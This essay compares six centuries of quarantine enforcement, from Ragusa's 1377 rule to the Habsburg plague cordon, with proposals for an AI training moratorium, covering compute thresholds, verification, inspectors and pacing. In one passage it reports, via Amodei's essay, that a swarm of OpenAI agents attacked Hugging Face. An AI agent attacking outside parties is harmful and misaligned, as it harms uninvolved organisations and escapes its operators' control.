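# What the history of quarantine enforcement implies for a moratorium on AI development

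## Quarantines, AI moratoria and what a comparison can show

Quarantine means keeping people, ships or goods that may carry a disease isolated for a fixed time, until it becomes clear whether they do. Mediterranean ports introduced it in the fourteenth century, and governments still use it. An AI moratorium, or pause, is a binding halt to developing artificial intelligence systems above a set level. So far it exists only in proposals. It is unrelated to the ban on state AI laws that American politicians also call a moratorium.

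Quarantines and AI moratoria both require people to give up something valuable now because of a harm that may never arrive, and both can fail if enough people evade them. Quarantine has a record of more than six centuries, including treaties, smuggling, riots and repeals, while AI moratoria have almost none. That difference is the reason to compare the two, and also a reason to be careful about what the comparison can prove.

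### Quarantine and related measures

In May 2026 the US authorities brought home 18 American passengers from the MV Hondius, a cruise ship with a hantavirus outbreak. NPR's *White House response to hantavirus and Ebola contrasts with COVID criticisms* (2026) reports that the strain can spread from person to person and can kill. All 18 went to the National Quarantine Unit in Omaha, some by way of other hospital units. According to Nebraska Medicine's *Hantavirus monitoring updates* (2026), symptoms can take up to 42 days to appear, so staff urged the passengers to stay that long. Twelve left early and continued their monitoring at home. By the end of the 42 days, doctors had found no cases in the group.

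One of the passengers had tested positive before landing, though he felt well. Staff took him first to a separate biocontainment unit and let him join the others once doctors had cleared him. He spent those first days in isolation, which is for people known to be infected. HHS's *What is the difference between isolation and quarantine?* explains that quarantine applies to people who have been exposed to a disease and may have it without knowing. A quarantine ends when the incubation period does, while isolation lasts until doctors have reason to think the patient is no longer a danger.

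Most of the people quarantined in Omaha stayed by consent. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked all 18 to remain until 31 May, the 21-day mark, and a CDC statement (2026) records legal quarantine orders for only two. AP's *US health officials order quarantine for 2 passengers from cruise ship* (2026) reported that such orders are rare, are used when someone objects to a request, and can be enforced with fines and prison.

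A sanitary cordon is a guarded line around or between territories that people may cross only at controlled points. In the eighteenth century the Habsburg monarchy kept one along its frontier with the Ottoman Empire, where travellers from the Ottoman side had to enter through official stations and quarantine there. A travel restriction bars or limits entry from an affected place, as the US ban over Ebola did in 2026. Robert Redfield, who ran the CDC during the first Trump administration, told NPR that the ban was reasonable but that Americans who needed treatment should have been allowed to return. Cordons and travel bans sort people by where they come from, so they require less knowledge about each traveller than a quarantine does, but they restrict many more healthy people. States have accepted limits on such measures under the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules of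 the World Health Organization (WHO).

A lazaretto was a station where people and goods served their quarantine. A bill of health was a certificate from the port of departure stating whether disease was present there. It was an early means of verification, since officials in one port had to decide whether to believe officials in another.

### What an AI moratorium would stop

Most proposals for a pause would pause the training of new models but leave existing ones in use. Current AI models are neural networks, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, software feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights whenever its output is wrong. A training run is this process from start to finish. The first and largest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI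 Safety Report 2026*.

Developers need so many chips because training a model takes a vast number of calculations. They measure compute, the processing power that goes into a model, by counting these elementary calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, uses a figure of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in its draft treaty for a halt. A single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so it would need more than 120 years to do that many. Ten thousand H100s would need under five days at that rate, though real runs fall well short of peak speed.

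The chips also have to exchange results constantly, so developers pack them together. *AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes warehouses full of specialised chips that draw as much power as small cities. Epoch tracks their construction through satellite images and building permits, and has found that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Scher and colleagues argue that a moratorium would be enforceable because developers need thousands of these expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors could count.

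It is uncertain how long that will remain true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers can now spread training across several data centres, which reduces their dependence on large central sites. They also get more of their gains from later stages of training, and from letting a finished model compute for longer when someone uses it. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one at a fraction of the cost. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, because it needs a stronger model to learn from, but it can spread capabilities that already exist. A moratorium based only on the number of operations in pre-training would miss much of this.

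A moratorium would need the participation of the frontier developers, the companies or state projects that train the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five of them, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, together used the equivalent of about six million H100 chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so the cloud companies would have to take part too. China would also have to take part, even though Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has, by Epoch AI's estimate, 7% of the capacity of the largest American site. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement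 might gain a couple of years.

Inspectors would also face a difficulty because the same chips do both permitted and forbidden work. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training and about half to serve users. In 2024, most of the research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. By counting chips, inspectors could establish how much a company could train, but they would need to know what the chips were doing to tell whether it was training.

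### Halting and pacing

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, brought the word into wide use in September 2026 with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (Amodei, 2026). Under pacing, companies take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders confirm it. The outsiders would include embedded evaluators, who inspect a company from inside with access like an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published two months later, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei had also disclosed a delay to training, which would count as pacing by a single company.

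People who want a halt think this is too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) proposed pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. Development would resume, slowly, only if the talks failed and China seemed set on racing. Much of the disagreement is about how much time safety work needs. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so cannot see how one country could manage alone.

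The choice between a halt and pacing also changes what an inspector has to find out. Under a halt, the inspector only has to establish whether a forbidden training run is under way. Under pacing, someone must judge whether a company took long enough and did the right things with the time, which satellite images can't show.

### Three tests for a restriction

Verification means finding out whether a party is keeping to a rule. A pause can be verified if states that distrust one another can detect a forbidden project before it finishes, without relying on the suspect's word. Since pre-training lasts weeks or months, an inspection that takes a year to arrange would come too late. The equivalent for a quarantine is learning that a port has plague before its ships arrive.

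Detecting a breach does not stop it, so sustained enforcement is a separate test. A restriction passes if the authorities can still prevent or punish breaches after years of operation, when evaders have studied the methods and guards have grown bored or poor, and if the remaining leaks are too small to defeat its purpose. The amount of leakage a restriction can tolerate depends on the danger. A cordon that turns back most infected travellers may still give a city useful time, but a pause on AI development may tolerate fewer breaches if a single completed project is enough to cause the harm the pause was meant to prevent.

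Political durability is the ability to survive changes of government, rising costs and the loss of public patience. A pause would pass this test if it outlasted at least one change of leadership in each of the main participating states, a period in which its costs were plain to everyone, and years without incident in which people began to ask why the rule was needed. A pause can fail this test while passing the other two, for example if a legislature votes to withdraw inspectors who are catching every breach.

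### What a precedent can prove

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study from the American research organisation RAND, compares four earlier technologies on the features that seemed to matter most for control.

| Technology | Poses a danger | Has military as well as civilian uses | Is hard for newcomers to enter | Depends on hardware or materials that a state can control |
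|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gene technology | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Vermeer's argument relies heavily on the last column. Efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons concentrated on fissile material, test explosions and missiles, because knowledge leaked and nobody could take it back. The US government failed to restrict encryption through export controls because anyone could copy the software. AI shares features with both, since training at the frontier needs scarce hardware but the finished model is a file that can be copied.

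Genetic engineering offers the closest precedent for a pause. In the 1970s scientists worried that modified microorganisms might cause cancer and voluntarily stopped certain experiments. Laboratories everywhere observed the moratorium, and in 1975 participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules for resuming the work. Four decades later scientists called for a similar halt to editing the genes of human embryos, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies. Other researchers had known about his work and had not stopped him, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Vermeer attributed the difference to the level of agreement. The earlier group was small and its worry was technical, whereas the later dispute involved ethics, more money and many more people.

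Vermeer concluded that a moratorium on AI would be unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks, and pointed to the 2023 open letter calling for one, which even many of its signatories ignored. Vermeer added that an incident that made catastrophic risk obvious to the public might change the outcome. Two gene-technology cases are weak evidence for either claim, because they differ in so many ways that no one can tell which difference decided the outcome.

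Cases of restraint are more common than the familiar arms races suggest. Governments pursued or considered more than thirty nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped radiological weapons, meant to scatter radioactive dust, although an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Such cases refute the claim that states always build whatever would give them an advantage, but they cannot show how likely restraint is. Weapons that nobody built leave few records, so any count is probably too low. Motives are also hard to separate, since a government that cites danger may have been short of money or may have doubted that the weapon would work. Nobody has listed all the technologies that states could have restrained, so the percentage they did restrain cannot be calculated.

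A precedent is good evidence for two more modest kinds of claim, that something is possible, because it has happened, and that a certain mechanism exists. For example, penalties for honest reporting can lead officials to conceal information, and people can be more patient with a rule when they know when it will end. Whether the mechanism will operate in a new case depends on conditions that someone has to check separately. "Half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half", according to Matthijs Maas, a scholar of technology governance whose work on nuclear arms control Vermeer used and quoted.

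The record of quarantines is also incomplete. It is hard to tell a quarantine that worked from one that had no infection to stop, because no outbreak follows either. No one in the Omaha group turned out to have hantavirus, so holding them there prevented no infections. The decision was still defensible given what doctors knew in May, when France, Spain and Canada had each found a further case among the ship's passengers, but a historian who judged quarantines by their visible results would call it useless.

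### Where the two cases differ

Quarantines targeted a disease that nobody wanted, even if merchants wanted the cargo that might carry it. A pause in AI development would hold back something that many people want. According to Epoch AI, around a billion people use OpenAI's products, and Amodei, while arguing for a slower pace, expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

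A quarantine ends after a known number of days, based roughly on the biology of the disease. A pause on AI development may have no end date. Scher and colleagues propose one that would last until developers can build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every mental task, without catastrophic risk, and they acknowledge that this might take decades. Such a pause is more like isolation, which ends when the patient is found to be no longer infectious, but there is not yet an agreed test for whether superintelligence can be built without that risk.

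The harm from an epidemic is visible in bodies and burial registers, even if this evidence comes too late to help the first city. Much of the risk from advanced AI is a forecast, though there have now been some real incidents. Amodei gives two reasons for pacing AI development, and one is the episode in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He grants that the attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, and the catastrophe he fears is an extrapolation from it.

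Finally, disease spreads by itself, mostly through people who do not intend to pass it on, whereas a frontier model exists only if an organisation decides to build it, raises the money and runs a data centre for months. A regulator therefore has identifiable parties to deal with, but those parties have reasons to evade the rules and the skill to do it. The difference from disease may be shrinking because AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, which is Amodei's other reason for wanting to slow down.

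## Ports, health boards and bills of health, 1377–1720

On 27 July 1377 the Great Council of Ragusa (now Dubrovnik), a small trading republic on the Adriatic, ordered travellers from places with plague to wait 30 days before entering the city. Plague had reached Europe three decades earlier and kept returning, and doctors had no treatment for it. According to *Learning from the past in the COVID-19 era*, newcomers waited on islands in front of the city. Any Ragusan who visited them had to stay for 30 days too, as did anyone who brought them food without the council's permission.

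Other cities, including Milan and Mantua in 1374, had barred travellers from infected places. *Lessons from the History of Quarantine, from Plague to Influenza A* describes armed guards on roads and at city gates who enforced such bans on pain of death. Ragusa could not shut people out in this way because it depended on trade with the East, where most of its epidemics came from. *The Old Port of Dubrovnik* (2002) presents the 30-day isolation period as a measure to protect both the city and its trade. *A City Facing the Plague* (Kralj-Brassard, 2016) describes the Ragusan approach as a compromise between stopping all traffic and allowing free movement, as the Ottoman Empire mostly did.

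Venice opened a permanent lazaretto in 1423 on an island about two kilometres from the city, and added a second in 1468. The wait grew to 40 days, and quarantine takes its name from *quaranta*, the Italian for forty. Historians disagree about who lengthened it. *Preventive Measures against Pandemics from the Beginning of Civilization to Nowadays* credits the Venetian Senate in 1448, while *Osler and the Infected Letter* credits Marseille in 1383.

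Ragusa had a permanent health office by 1390, and by the middle of the sixteenth century every major city in northern Italy had one. These health boards could make rules, judge offenders and carry out sentences. Few of their members were doctors. Cipolla (1973), in *Origini e sviluppi degli uffici di Sanità in Italia*, found that administrators ran them, at first ordinary citizens and later nobles. In a port, members often had money in shipping. That could make them strict, since a city with a reputation for plague lost its trade, but also lenient towards a particular cargo.

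### A cargo from Tunis

In the autumn of 1611, Jacopo Rivarolla, from La Spezia on the Genoese coast, twice passed through the Tuscan port of Livorno on his way home with goods from Tunis. *Health passes, print and public health in early modern Europe* (Bamji, 2019) examines more than 200 health passes, including his. Historians can use these passes, along with health board records and travellers' accounts, to follow a cargo like his through the system.

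Ships carried a bill of health from their port of departure. In 1632 officials in Naples gave one to the captain of the *Santa Maria del Rosario*, a small boat bound for Civitavecchia, the port of Rome. On a sheet decorated with coats of arms and a view of the city, they named the five sailors, declared Naples free of infectious disease and asked that the boat be allowed to trade. Printers used woodcuts of civic arms or patron saints partly because pictures were harder to forge than text. Officials dated the forms to prevent reuse, and some added wax seals. They described travellers less carefully. Most of the men in Bamji's sample whose appearance is recorded are of ordinary height with chestnut hair, and she concludes that officials cared more about how many people were travelling, and from where, than about who they were.

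As the boat neared land, guards tried to keep it away from any beach where it could unload unseen. Cliff, Smallman-Raynor and Stevens (2009), in *Controlling the Geographical Spread of Infectious Disease*, reconstructed these defences from maps in Italian archives. Armed sailing boats patrolled offshore. Two to five soldiers manned each observation post on the coast. Each post was within sight of the next, and the soldiers signalled by semaphore in daylight and by beacon at night. In some places cavalry waited behind the posts. The oldest of the maps dates from 1699, so they are better evidence for the eighteenth century than for Rivarolla's time, although many of the stone towers were already standing.

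In port, health officers read the bill and asked the captain where he had loaded, where he had stopped and whether anyone had fallen ill. The questions mattered because a bill described a port on the day the ship left it, which might have been weeks earlier. At La Spezia, clerks recorded these conversations in registers alongside the details of the passes.

When a health board had banned or suspended trade with a place, it detained arrivals from there even if they carried clean bills of health. Officers also detained travellers who had no pass. Fynes Moryson, an Englishman who entered Italy in 1594, wrote that they shut such travellers up for 40 days and made no exceptions, though they provided decent lodging and whatever food the traveller liked.

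Quarantine could last longer for goods than for people. Officials thought that wool, cotton and cloth held infection, reasonably, since infected fleas can survive in them. Disinfecting such goods in Ragusa's lazaretto took 45 to 60 days, and in one case in 1691 it took 80. Ragusans treated food traded at the land border more quickly, by washing vegetables, melting butter and singeing cheese in small pieces.

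At the end the ship received pratique, permission to deal with the port. Rivarolla also left Livorno with a new pass, whose printed text described how the lazaretto there had disinfected his goods. The officers at La Spezia therefore had to trust both that the pass was truthful and that Livorno had disinfected the goods properly.

### The health boards' letters

The boards sought out news of disease rather than waiting for ships to bring it. In quiet times Florence's board exchanged letters every two weeks with each of eleven cities, including Genoa, Venice and Milan, and in an emergency it wrote several times a week. States also kept spies and, later, official observers in one another's cities. If a board had good reason to suspect disease somewhere, it issued a suspension, which briefly halted ordinary trade and travel. If it was certain, it issued a ban, which lasted longer. Under either,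 people and goods could enter only through a few places with quarantine stations.

One board's ban tended to lead to others. At the end of June 1656 Venice banned travellers from Rome because Florence, Bologna and Ferrara had already done so. In 1679 Ferrara announced that it was copying Venice's restrictions on German and Austrian cities. Bans therefore spread quickly, but a single admission of plague could cut a city off from most of its markets.

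In 1676 Ragusa's city physician, Gaspar Crivelari, mentioned in a letter to the Venetian governor of Dalmatia that two Ragusan merchants had died of plague. Italian ports withdrew free trade from Ragusan ships for several years. The Ragusan government tried Crivelari in secret, and the executioner strangled him in prison on the day of the verdict.

In 1691 the Senate understated the outbreak in its letters, which Kralj-Brassard compared with the health office's registers. It did inform the states with which Ragusa traded after a boy died in the foundling hospital on 9 January. But when it asked Naples on 1 March for permission to import food, it claimed that the city had had no new case since 11 February. The health office had recorded a sick maid on 23 February, in a household with a property just outside the walls, and within two weeks of the letter people inside the walls were dying again.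 On 10 April the Senate assured its envoy in Vienna that several weeks had passed without a case, though it did not celebrate the end of the plague until June.

The Senate had strong reasons for this. Ragusans were hungry, and fighting the plague cost the state about 10,000 ducats, roughly a seventh of its yearly spending earlier in the century. Lost trade added to the cost. An earlier epidemic, in 1526, had cost about 40,000 ducats, more than the price of three of the republic's war galleys.

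The governments of Genoa, Livorno and Marseille spread bad news about one another's health to capture trade, according to research by the historian Guillaume Calafat that is cited in *La quotidiana emergenza* (Calcagno and Palermo, 2017). Health boards were also more lenient with their trading partners. In the late seventeenth century, Livorno treated ships from Provence harshly to retaliate for a 20% French duty on eastern goods that had stopped at other ports. A board that received a letter therefore had to allow for concealment by the city concerned and exaggeration by its competitors. Boards usually compared several sources. Ragusa, for example, got some of its news of plague in Bosnia, just across its border, from its consul on the other side of the Adriatic.

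### The agreement of 1652

Florence, Genoa and the papacy drew up a convention in 1652, when plague had reached Sardinia, that would have made these letters less important. The three states were to follow common health rules in their main ports, Livorno, Genoa and Civitavecchia. Each would also let the other two station health board officers in its harbour, where they could watch how it handled suspect ships.

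Cipolla (1981), in *Fighting the Plague in Seventeenth-Century Italy*, presents the attempt at a health agreement among Italian states as a case in which fully sovereign states gave up some of their freedom of decision for the sake of "common health". Tuscany and Genoa quickly reached an arrangement, but efforts to bring in the papacy and Naples achieved little. According to Cliff and colleagues, that arrangement collapsed a few years later, and states attempted nothing like it for another two centuries.

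Several things could have weakened the agreement, though none is a proven cause. Ceccarelli (2021), in *Rome, 1656-57*, notes that Rome and Naples, unlike the other Italian states, had no permanent health office, so they had no standing body of experts to send abroad or to receive visitors. Relations between the pope and Genoa were also bad, and in December 1652 he threatened the Genoese with excommunication after disputes over jurisdiction. Genoa and Livorno were also competing for the same ships.

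Plague then moved up the coast from Naples to Rome, and from there to Genoa. Martini (2021), following the historian Giovanni Assereto, reports that Genoa's health system had gone into action earlier, as soon as plague appeared in Sardinia. Even so, the epidemic of 1656–57 probably killed half of the city's population, with as many as 7,500 deaths a week at its peak.

Genoa's resident minister in Rome, Agostino Pinelli, wrote letters that show how little a resident may learn if he depends on his hosts. On 10 June 1656 he reported four suspicious deaths in an innkeeper's family. He added that seven of Rome's best physicians had ruled out plague, and he thought the innkeeper's wife had probably died from drinking too much water. Two weeks later he wrote that there were clear cases of plague in the city. Pinelli was a diplomat and could not examine the bodies. A health officer with access to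 the harbour might have done better, but the papacy had never admitted one.

### Evasion and punishment

Governments expected people to cheat. Venice legislated in 1544 and again in 1630 against false passes and against notaries who charged for genuine ones. When the French writer Michel de Montaigne reached Verona in 1580, he suspected that officials kept up the custom for the fees. Later that decade, printers began to put "free of charge" in large type at the top of the forms, which removed one reason for avoiding them. The authorities also repeatedly forbade travellers to add people to a party after an official had issued its pass. These rules are good evidence that fraud was a known problem, but they don't show how common it was, because a successful forgery looks like any other pass in an archive.

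Ragusa's records contain more about individual offenders. *Expelling the Plague*, by Blažina Tomić and Blažina, draws on them for a history of the city's quarantines and prosecutions. The registers from 1691 show that the government did not trust its own guards. It threatened a nobleman who was watching two quarantined noble families with prison and the loss of his pay, and it set a fine for soldiers who disobeyed orders. It also offered 50 ducats to anyone who reported an offender. A soldier on the quarantine island of Lokrum earned four grossi a day, a twentieth of what the nobleman in charge earned. At 40 grossi to the ducat, the reward equalled 500 days of the soldier's wages. Guards on such low pay would have been cheap to bribe, and the large reward for informers made bribery riskier.

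Punishments depended on rank. During the confinement of the city's households, the Senate punished rule-breakers of the highest ranks with a fine of 50 ducats and a month's confinement, in a monastery for men or at home for women. Offenders from the lower orders faced a month in prison. Health officials could also order up to three rounds of squassation, a torture in which the victim was hung by a rope from bound arms and dropped with a jerk. Elsewhere the penalty could be death. An etching of Rome in 1656 shows the execution of people who had broken quarantine, and in Civitavecchia that year the authorities ordered guards to shoot anyone who tried to leave.

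The Ragusans were often milder than their rules. When people on Lokrum rebelled against the captain and his soldiers, the Senate voted nine to eight against sending 20 more soldiers that evening to arrest them, and ordered an investigation instead. A barber received four months in prison and a trumpeter one month. Health officials suspected a cloth merchant named Ivan Findela of illegal trading after his maid died of plague, and they burned his country house with all its stock. Findela protested that he had followed every rule. The Senate later paid him 656 ducats for a loss he put at more than 1,000.

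The government also tried to give people less reason to smuggle by letting villagers trade across the border at supervised markets twice a week and by distributing food from state stores. Village officials called the roll of every household several times a day. If anyone was missing, they sealed the house and investigated.

The city of Ragusa had one outbreak in the seventeenth century, while the Venetian-ruled cities further up the coast, which had access to similar methods, had at least ten. Kralj-Brassard credits Ragusa's organisation, money and cooperation, but also its small size and stable border. The Venetian cities were on the front line of wars with the Ottomans, and armed bands crossed the frontier with stolen and sometimes infected goods. We cannot tell how much of the difference came from better enforcement and how much from an easier border.

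### Marseille, 1720

By 1720 Marseille had gone 70 years without a major plague, although its ships traded constantly with infected ports. A health office run by unpaid intendants, many of them merchants, sorted arriving ships by their bills of health and their captains' statements. It sent ships with plague aboard to Jarre, a deserted island some distance from the city, and less dangerous cargoes to the lazaretto just outside the walls.

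The *Grand-Saint-Antoine* left Marseille in July 1719 to buy cloth and cotton in the eastern Mediterranean. At Sidon and Tripoli, in what is now Lebanon, French consuls gave its captain, Jean-Baptiste Chataud, clean bills of health. The one from Sidon was dated 31 January 1720, and the consul may well have believed it was accurate. Soon after the ship left Tripoli in April, a passenger died, followed by several sailors and the ship's surgeon. More men died when it reached Livorno in May, where doctors blamed a malignant fever and the port refused to admit the ship.

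Chataud reached Marseille on 25 May and told the health office about the deaths. The intendants now had a clean bill that was months old, a warning from Livorno and a captain who admitted that part of his crew had died. Someone added a note to the record of his statement, attributing the deaths to bad food.

The cargo was worth about 300,000 livres, and the owners hoped to sell part of it at the great fair at Beaucaire, which opened on 22 July. Jean-Baptiste Estelle, the first of the four magistrates who governed Marseille, was one of the owners, and Chataud also had a share.

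On 27 May another sailor died, and the intendants decided to send the ship to Jarre. Two days later they let the more valuable goods go to the lazaretto and ordered only the cotton to Jarre. On 3 June they allowed all the cargo into the lazaretto. The office's surgeon examined the dead and reported no sign of plague. The passengers went free on 14 June, after about the normal wait for people from a ship with clean papers.

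In the last week of June the porters who had handled the bales began to die, and the intendants finally sent the ship to Jarre. By then people were dying in the streets of the old town, perhaps because someone had smuggled cloth out of the lazaretto. Two physicians recognised plague on 9 July, but the magistrates played it down for weeks. Estimates of the dead run from about 30,000 to 50,000 in Marseille, out of some 90,000 inhabitants, and from about 90,000 to 120,000 in Provence as a whole, including Marseille, even though troops eventually put a cordon around the region.

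No document proves that the owners influenced the intendants. The surgeon's reports gave the intendants a medical excuse, and they may have trusted a routine that had worked for decades. But they relaxed their decision twice in a week, each time to the owners' advantage, even though they knew of deaths that had led Livorno to turn the ship away. Commercial pressure explains these changes better than medical error alone.

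### Inspecting AI developers

Marseille's officials had most of the information they needed, so a more accurate bill of health might not have saved the city. The weakness was that men from the merchant community decided how to treat a merchant's cargo. An AI company that certified its own compliance with a pause would be in a similar position, because it would know more than anyone else about its training runs but also lose the most by reporting a breach. A national regulator might do little better if its government wanted the company to win a race, just as Ragusa's Senate wanted its ships to keep trading.

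Livorno, which had no share in the cargo, judged the same ship more strictly. But it was also Marseille's competitor, and it had sometimes been strict with ships from Provence for reasons other than health. An inspector from a rival state has little reason to overlook a violation but may have reason to invent one. The agreement of 1652 addressed this by making inspections mutual, so a false accusation in Genoa could lead to one in Livorno. The United States and China could exchange inspectors on the same principle. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposal are a version of the resident officer, and Pinelli's experience suggests that they would need to examine systems themselves rather than rely on the company's experts.

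Resident officers were practical because most legal trade passed through a few harbours. Guarding the coast between the harbours took far more people. At the end of the seventeenth century, Genoa mobilised about 40,000 for its coastal posts, according to Calcagno and Palermo. Frontier AI is similarly concentrated for now. A few companies train the leading models in very large data centres, where inspectors could be stationed during training. Inspectors would have much more trouble with copies of a finished model, or with training spread over many smaller sites.

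Forty days in a lazaretto also tested the bill of health, because if officials at the port of departure had lied, someone would often fall ill during the wait. Waiting does not expose a false statement about a training run in the same way. An inspector would have to find the evidence, and a developer could use the delay to hide it.

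## Land cordons and the cholera revolts, 1720–1871

After plague escaped from Marseille in 1720, the French government had to contain it on land, where a traveller could avoid a checkpoint by walking around it. Troops closed the routes out of Provence. *Monitoring migrations* (Pešalj, 2019) reports that people could cross the lines only with a health certificate and an essential reason to travel. In 1721 workmen built about 27 kilometres of dry-stone wall through the hills east of Avignon to protect the papal territory there. Plague reached Avignon soon after they finished, and French soldiers then guarded the wall to keep the territory's residents in. Most of France escaped the disease, and the measures may well have been the reason, according to *The last great plagues in Europe* (Slack, 2021).

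England had a political fight over cordons even though it had no plague cases. The Quarantine Act of 1721 allowed the government to take people from infected houses by force and to surround an infected town with trenches and guards. Opponents said such powers belonged in France, under an absolute monarch. Some physicians argued that plague came from unhealthy places and did not pass between people, in which case a cordon would only trap the healthy near the cause. Parliament repealed the harshest clauses in 1722. By then the danger from Provence was fading and an election was approaching, so members had little to gain by defending the clauses.

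### The Habsburg cordon

The Habsburg monarchy, which ruled Austria, Bohemia and Hungary, shared a land border of about 1,800 kilometres with the Ottoman Empire. Plague was nearly always present somewhere on the Ottoman side, so the monarchy could not wait for the danger to pass. Temporary cordons had failed to stop an epidemic that reached Vienna in 1712. They also stopped trade, from which the monarchy expected large profits after signing a commercial treaty with the Ottomans in 1718. From the late 1720s it therefore kept its cordon in place even in healthy years, so that merchants could continue to cross after a quarantine. Gunther Rothenberg's 1973 study, *The Austrian Sanitary Cordon and the Control of the Bubonic Plague*, dates the permanent cordon from 1770, but Pešalj found that the monarchy only codified existing rules that year, most of which it had enforced for four decades.

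The guards came from the Military Border, a strip of territory where the state gave families land in return for the men's military service. They manned watchtowers within sight of one another, patrolled the ground between them for signs of illegal crossings, and fired shots at night to warn the next post. A battalion of boatmen patrolled the Danube and the Sava. The number of guards and the length of quarantine depended on how close the plague was.

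| State of alert | Minimum number of guards (1823 estimate) | Quarantine for people before 1785 | Quarantine for people from 1785 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plague reported nearby | 4,179 | 21 days | None for most travellers |
| Plague suspected, or present in distant Ottoman provinces | 6,798 | 28 days | 10 days |
| Plague at the border | 10,066 | 42 days, or complete closure | 20 days |

In practice the waits were sometimes longer. Bronza (2019), in *Austrian Measures for Prevention and Control of the Plague Epidemic*, gives 84 days for the worst periods of the 1760s, when some crossings had a preliminary station as well as a main one and a traveller could spend 42 days in each.

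Officials needed news from the Ottoman side to set the right level of quarantine. In November 1755 Johann Paitsch, who ran the quarantine station at Pančevo, near Belgrade, heard rumours of plague around Niš and Sofia. He sent a villager named Dimo Sifkovith, disguised as a merchant, to tour the Balkans. Greek merchants from the Ottoman town of Grocka paid two thirds of the cost of the disguise because they expected him to find no plague and so spare them a longer quarantine. He returned in January and reported no plague. Merchants could also invent outbreaks, since a closed border raised the price of goods that had already crossed it.

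In a harsher test of cargo, the stations had servants put their bare arms into bales of cotton and wool, or sleep on packages of fur, to see whether they fell ill. In February 1768 three servants who had been sleeping on sheep fleeces at Zemun, across the river from Belgrade, came down with bubonic plague.

### Who paid for it

The border soldiers received no pay for guarding the cordon and covered their own expenses. They also built the watch houses, and their taxes paid their officers. Because they served in weekly shifts and some needed four days to reach their posts, the cordon occupied about three times as many men as were on guard at once. In 1823 the average soldier spent 52 days a year on cordon duty when there was no plague. In 1817 men of the Gradiška regiment in Slavonia spent 168 days on the cordon and 94 on other duties, which left them little time to farm the land they had received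 for serving. The work was also dull. Guards usually reported that "there was nothing to report". Imbro Tkalac visited his brother at a post as a boy in 1834 and found him reading Walter Scott's novels to get through his duty.

This labour was cheap because the men could not refuse it. Sons inherited the obligation, and a visitor in 1786 objected to calling such people free peasants. The monarchy also had good reasons besides plague control to keep the border regiments. Around the time of the Seven Years' War (1756–63), they made up about a quarter of the monarchy's army, and even on campaign they cost a quarter as much as regular troops. On the cordon they caught deserters, bandits, smugglers and subjects trying to emigrate.

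Transylvania, at the eastern end, had no Military Border until the 1760s. The customs office there paid armed peasants to guard the mountain paths. A physician named Grosse inspected them in 1752 and concluded that they stopped strangers, but that the country was practically open to local people on both sides. Vienna ordered shooting practice, surprise inspections and a change of guards every two weeks, and banned guards from serving in their home districts. Officials enforced these orders poorly, and within a few years the government disbanded the peasants and formed border regiments in their place.

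### Smuggling and exceptions

A 1766 decree ordered guards to warn anyone crossing outside the official stations, shoot those who did not turn back, burn the bodies and confiscate the goods. Travellers who used false papers or lied about where they had come from faced the death penalty, as did local people who helped them. An innkeeper who failed to report an illegal traveller could be sentenced to two years of digging trenches.

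Courts often imposed much lighter sentences on local people. In the summer of 1762 Vuck Jankovics of Zemun left his wife and crossed the Danube to Belgrade with his lover, in a boat they had arranged in advance. At the wife's request, his friend Marin Vojkovics then slipped across several times to beg him to come home. The authorities learned of these trips only in December 1763, when Vuck returned, saying that his lover's spells had broken, and the neighbours saw him. Marin received fifty lashes.

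Pešalj argues that this watching by neighbours did more to keep the border closed than the guards did. Officials moved scattered households into villages with the houses in rows, partly so that people could watch one another, and gave informers a third of the value of smuggled goods. But court files record the people who were caught, and Marin's trips would be unknown if his friend had stayed in Belgrade. Smugglers also got goods through. In 1756 they worked with merchants on both banks of the river Una to take six bales of sheepskin across by night, then tried to sell them at a market in Zagreb.

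The authorities reduced smuggling partly by making it less necessary. When plague spread through Bosnia in 1763, Vienna stopped all trade with the province. People in Lika, a poor district at the western end of the border, depended on Bosnian grain and began to starve. The local commander feared that everyone would emigrate. After three bad harvests, only a third of the soldiers in the wider military district were fit for service.

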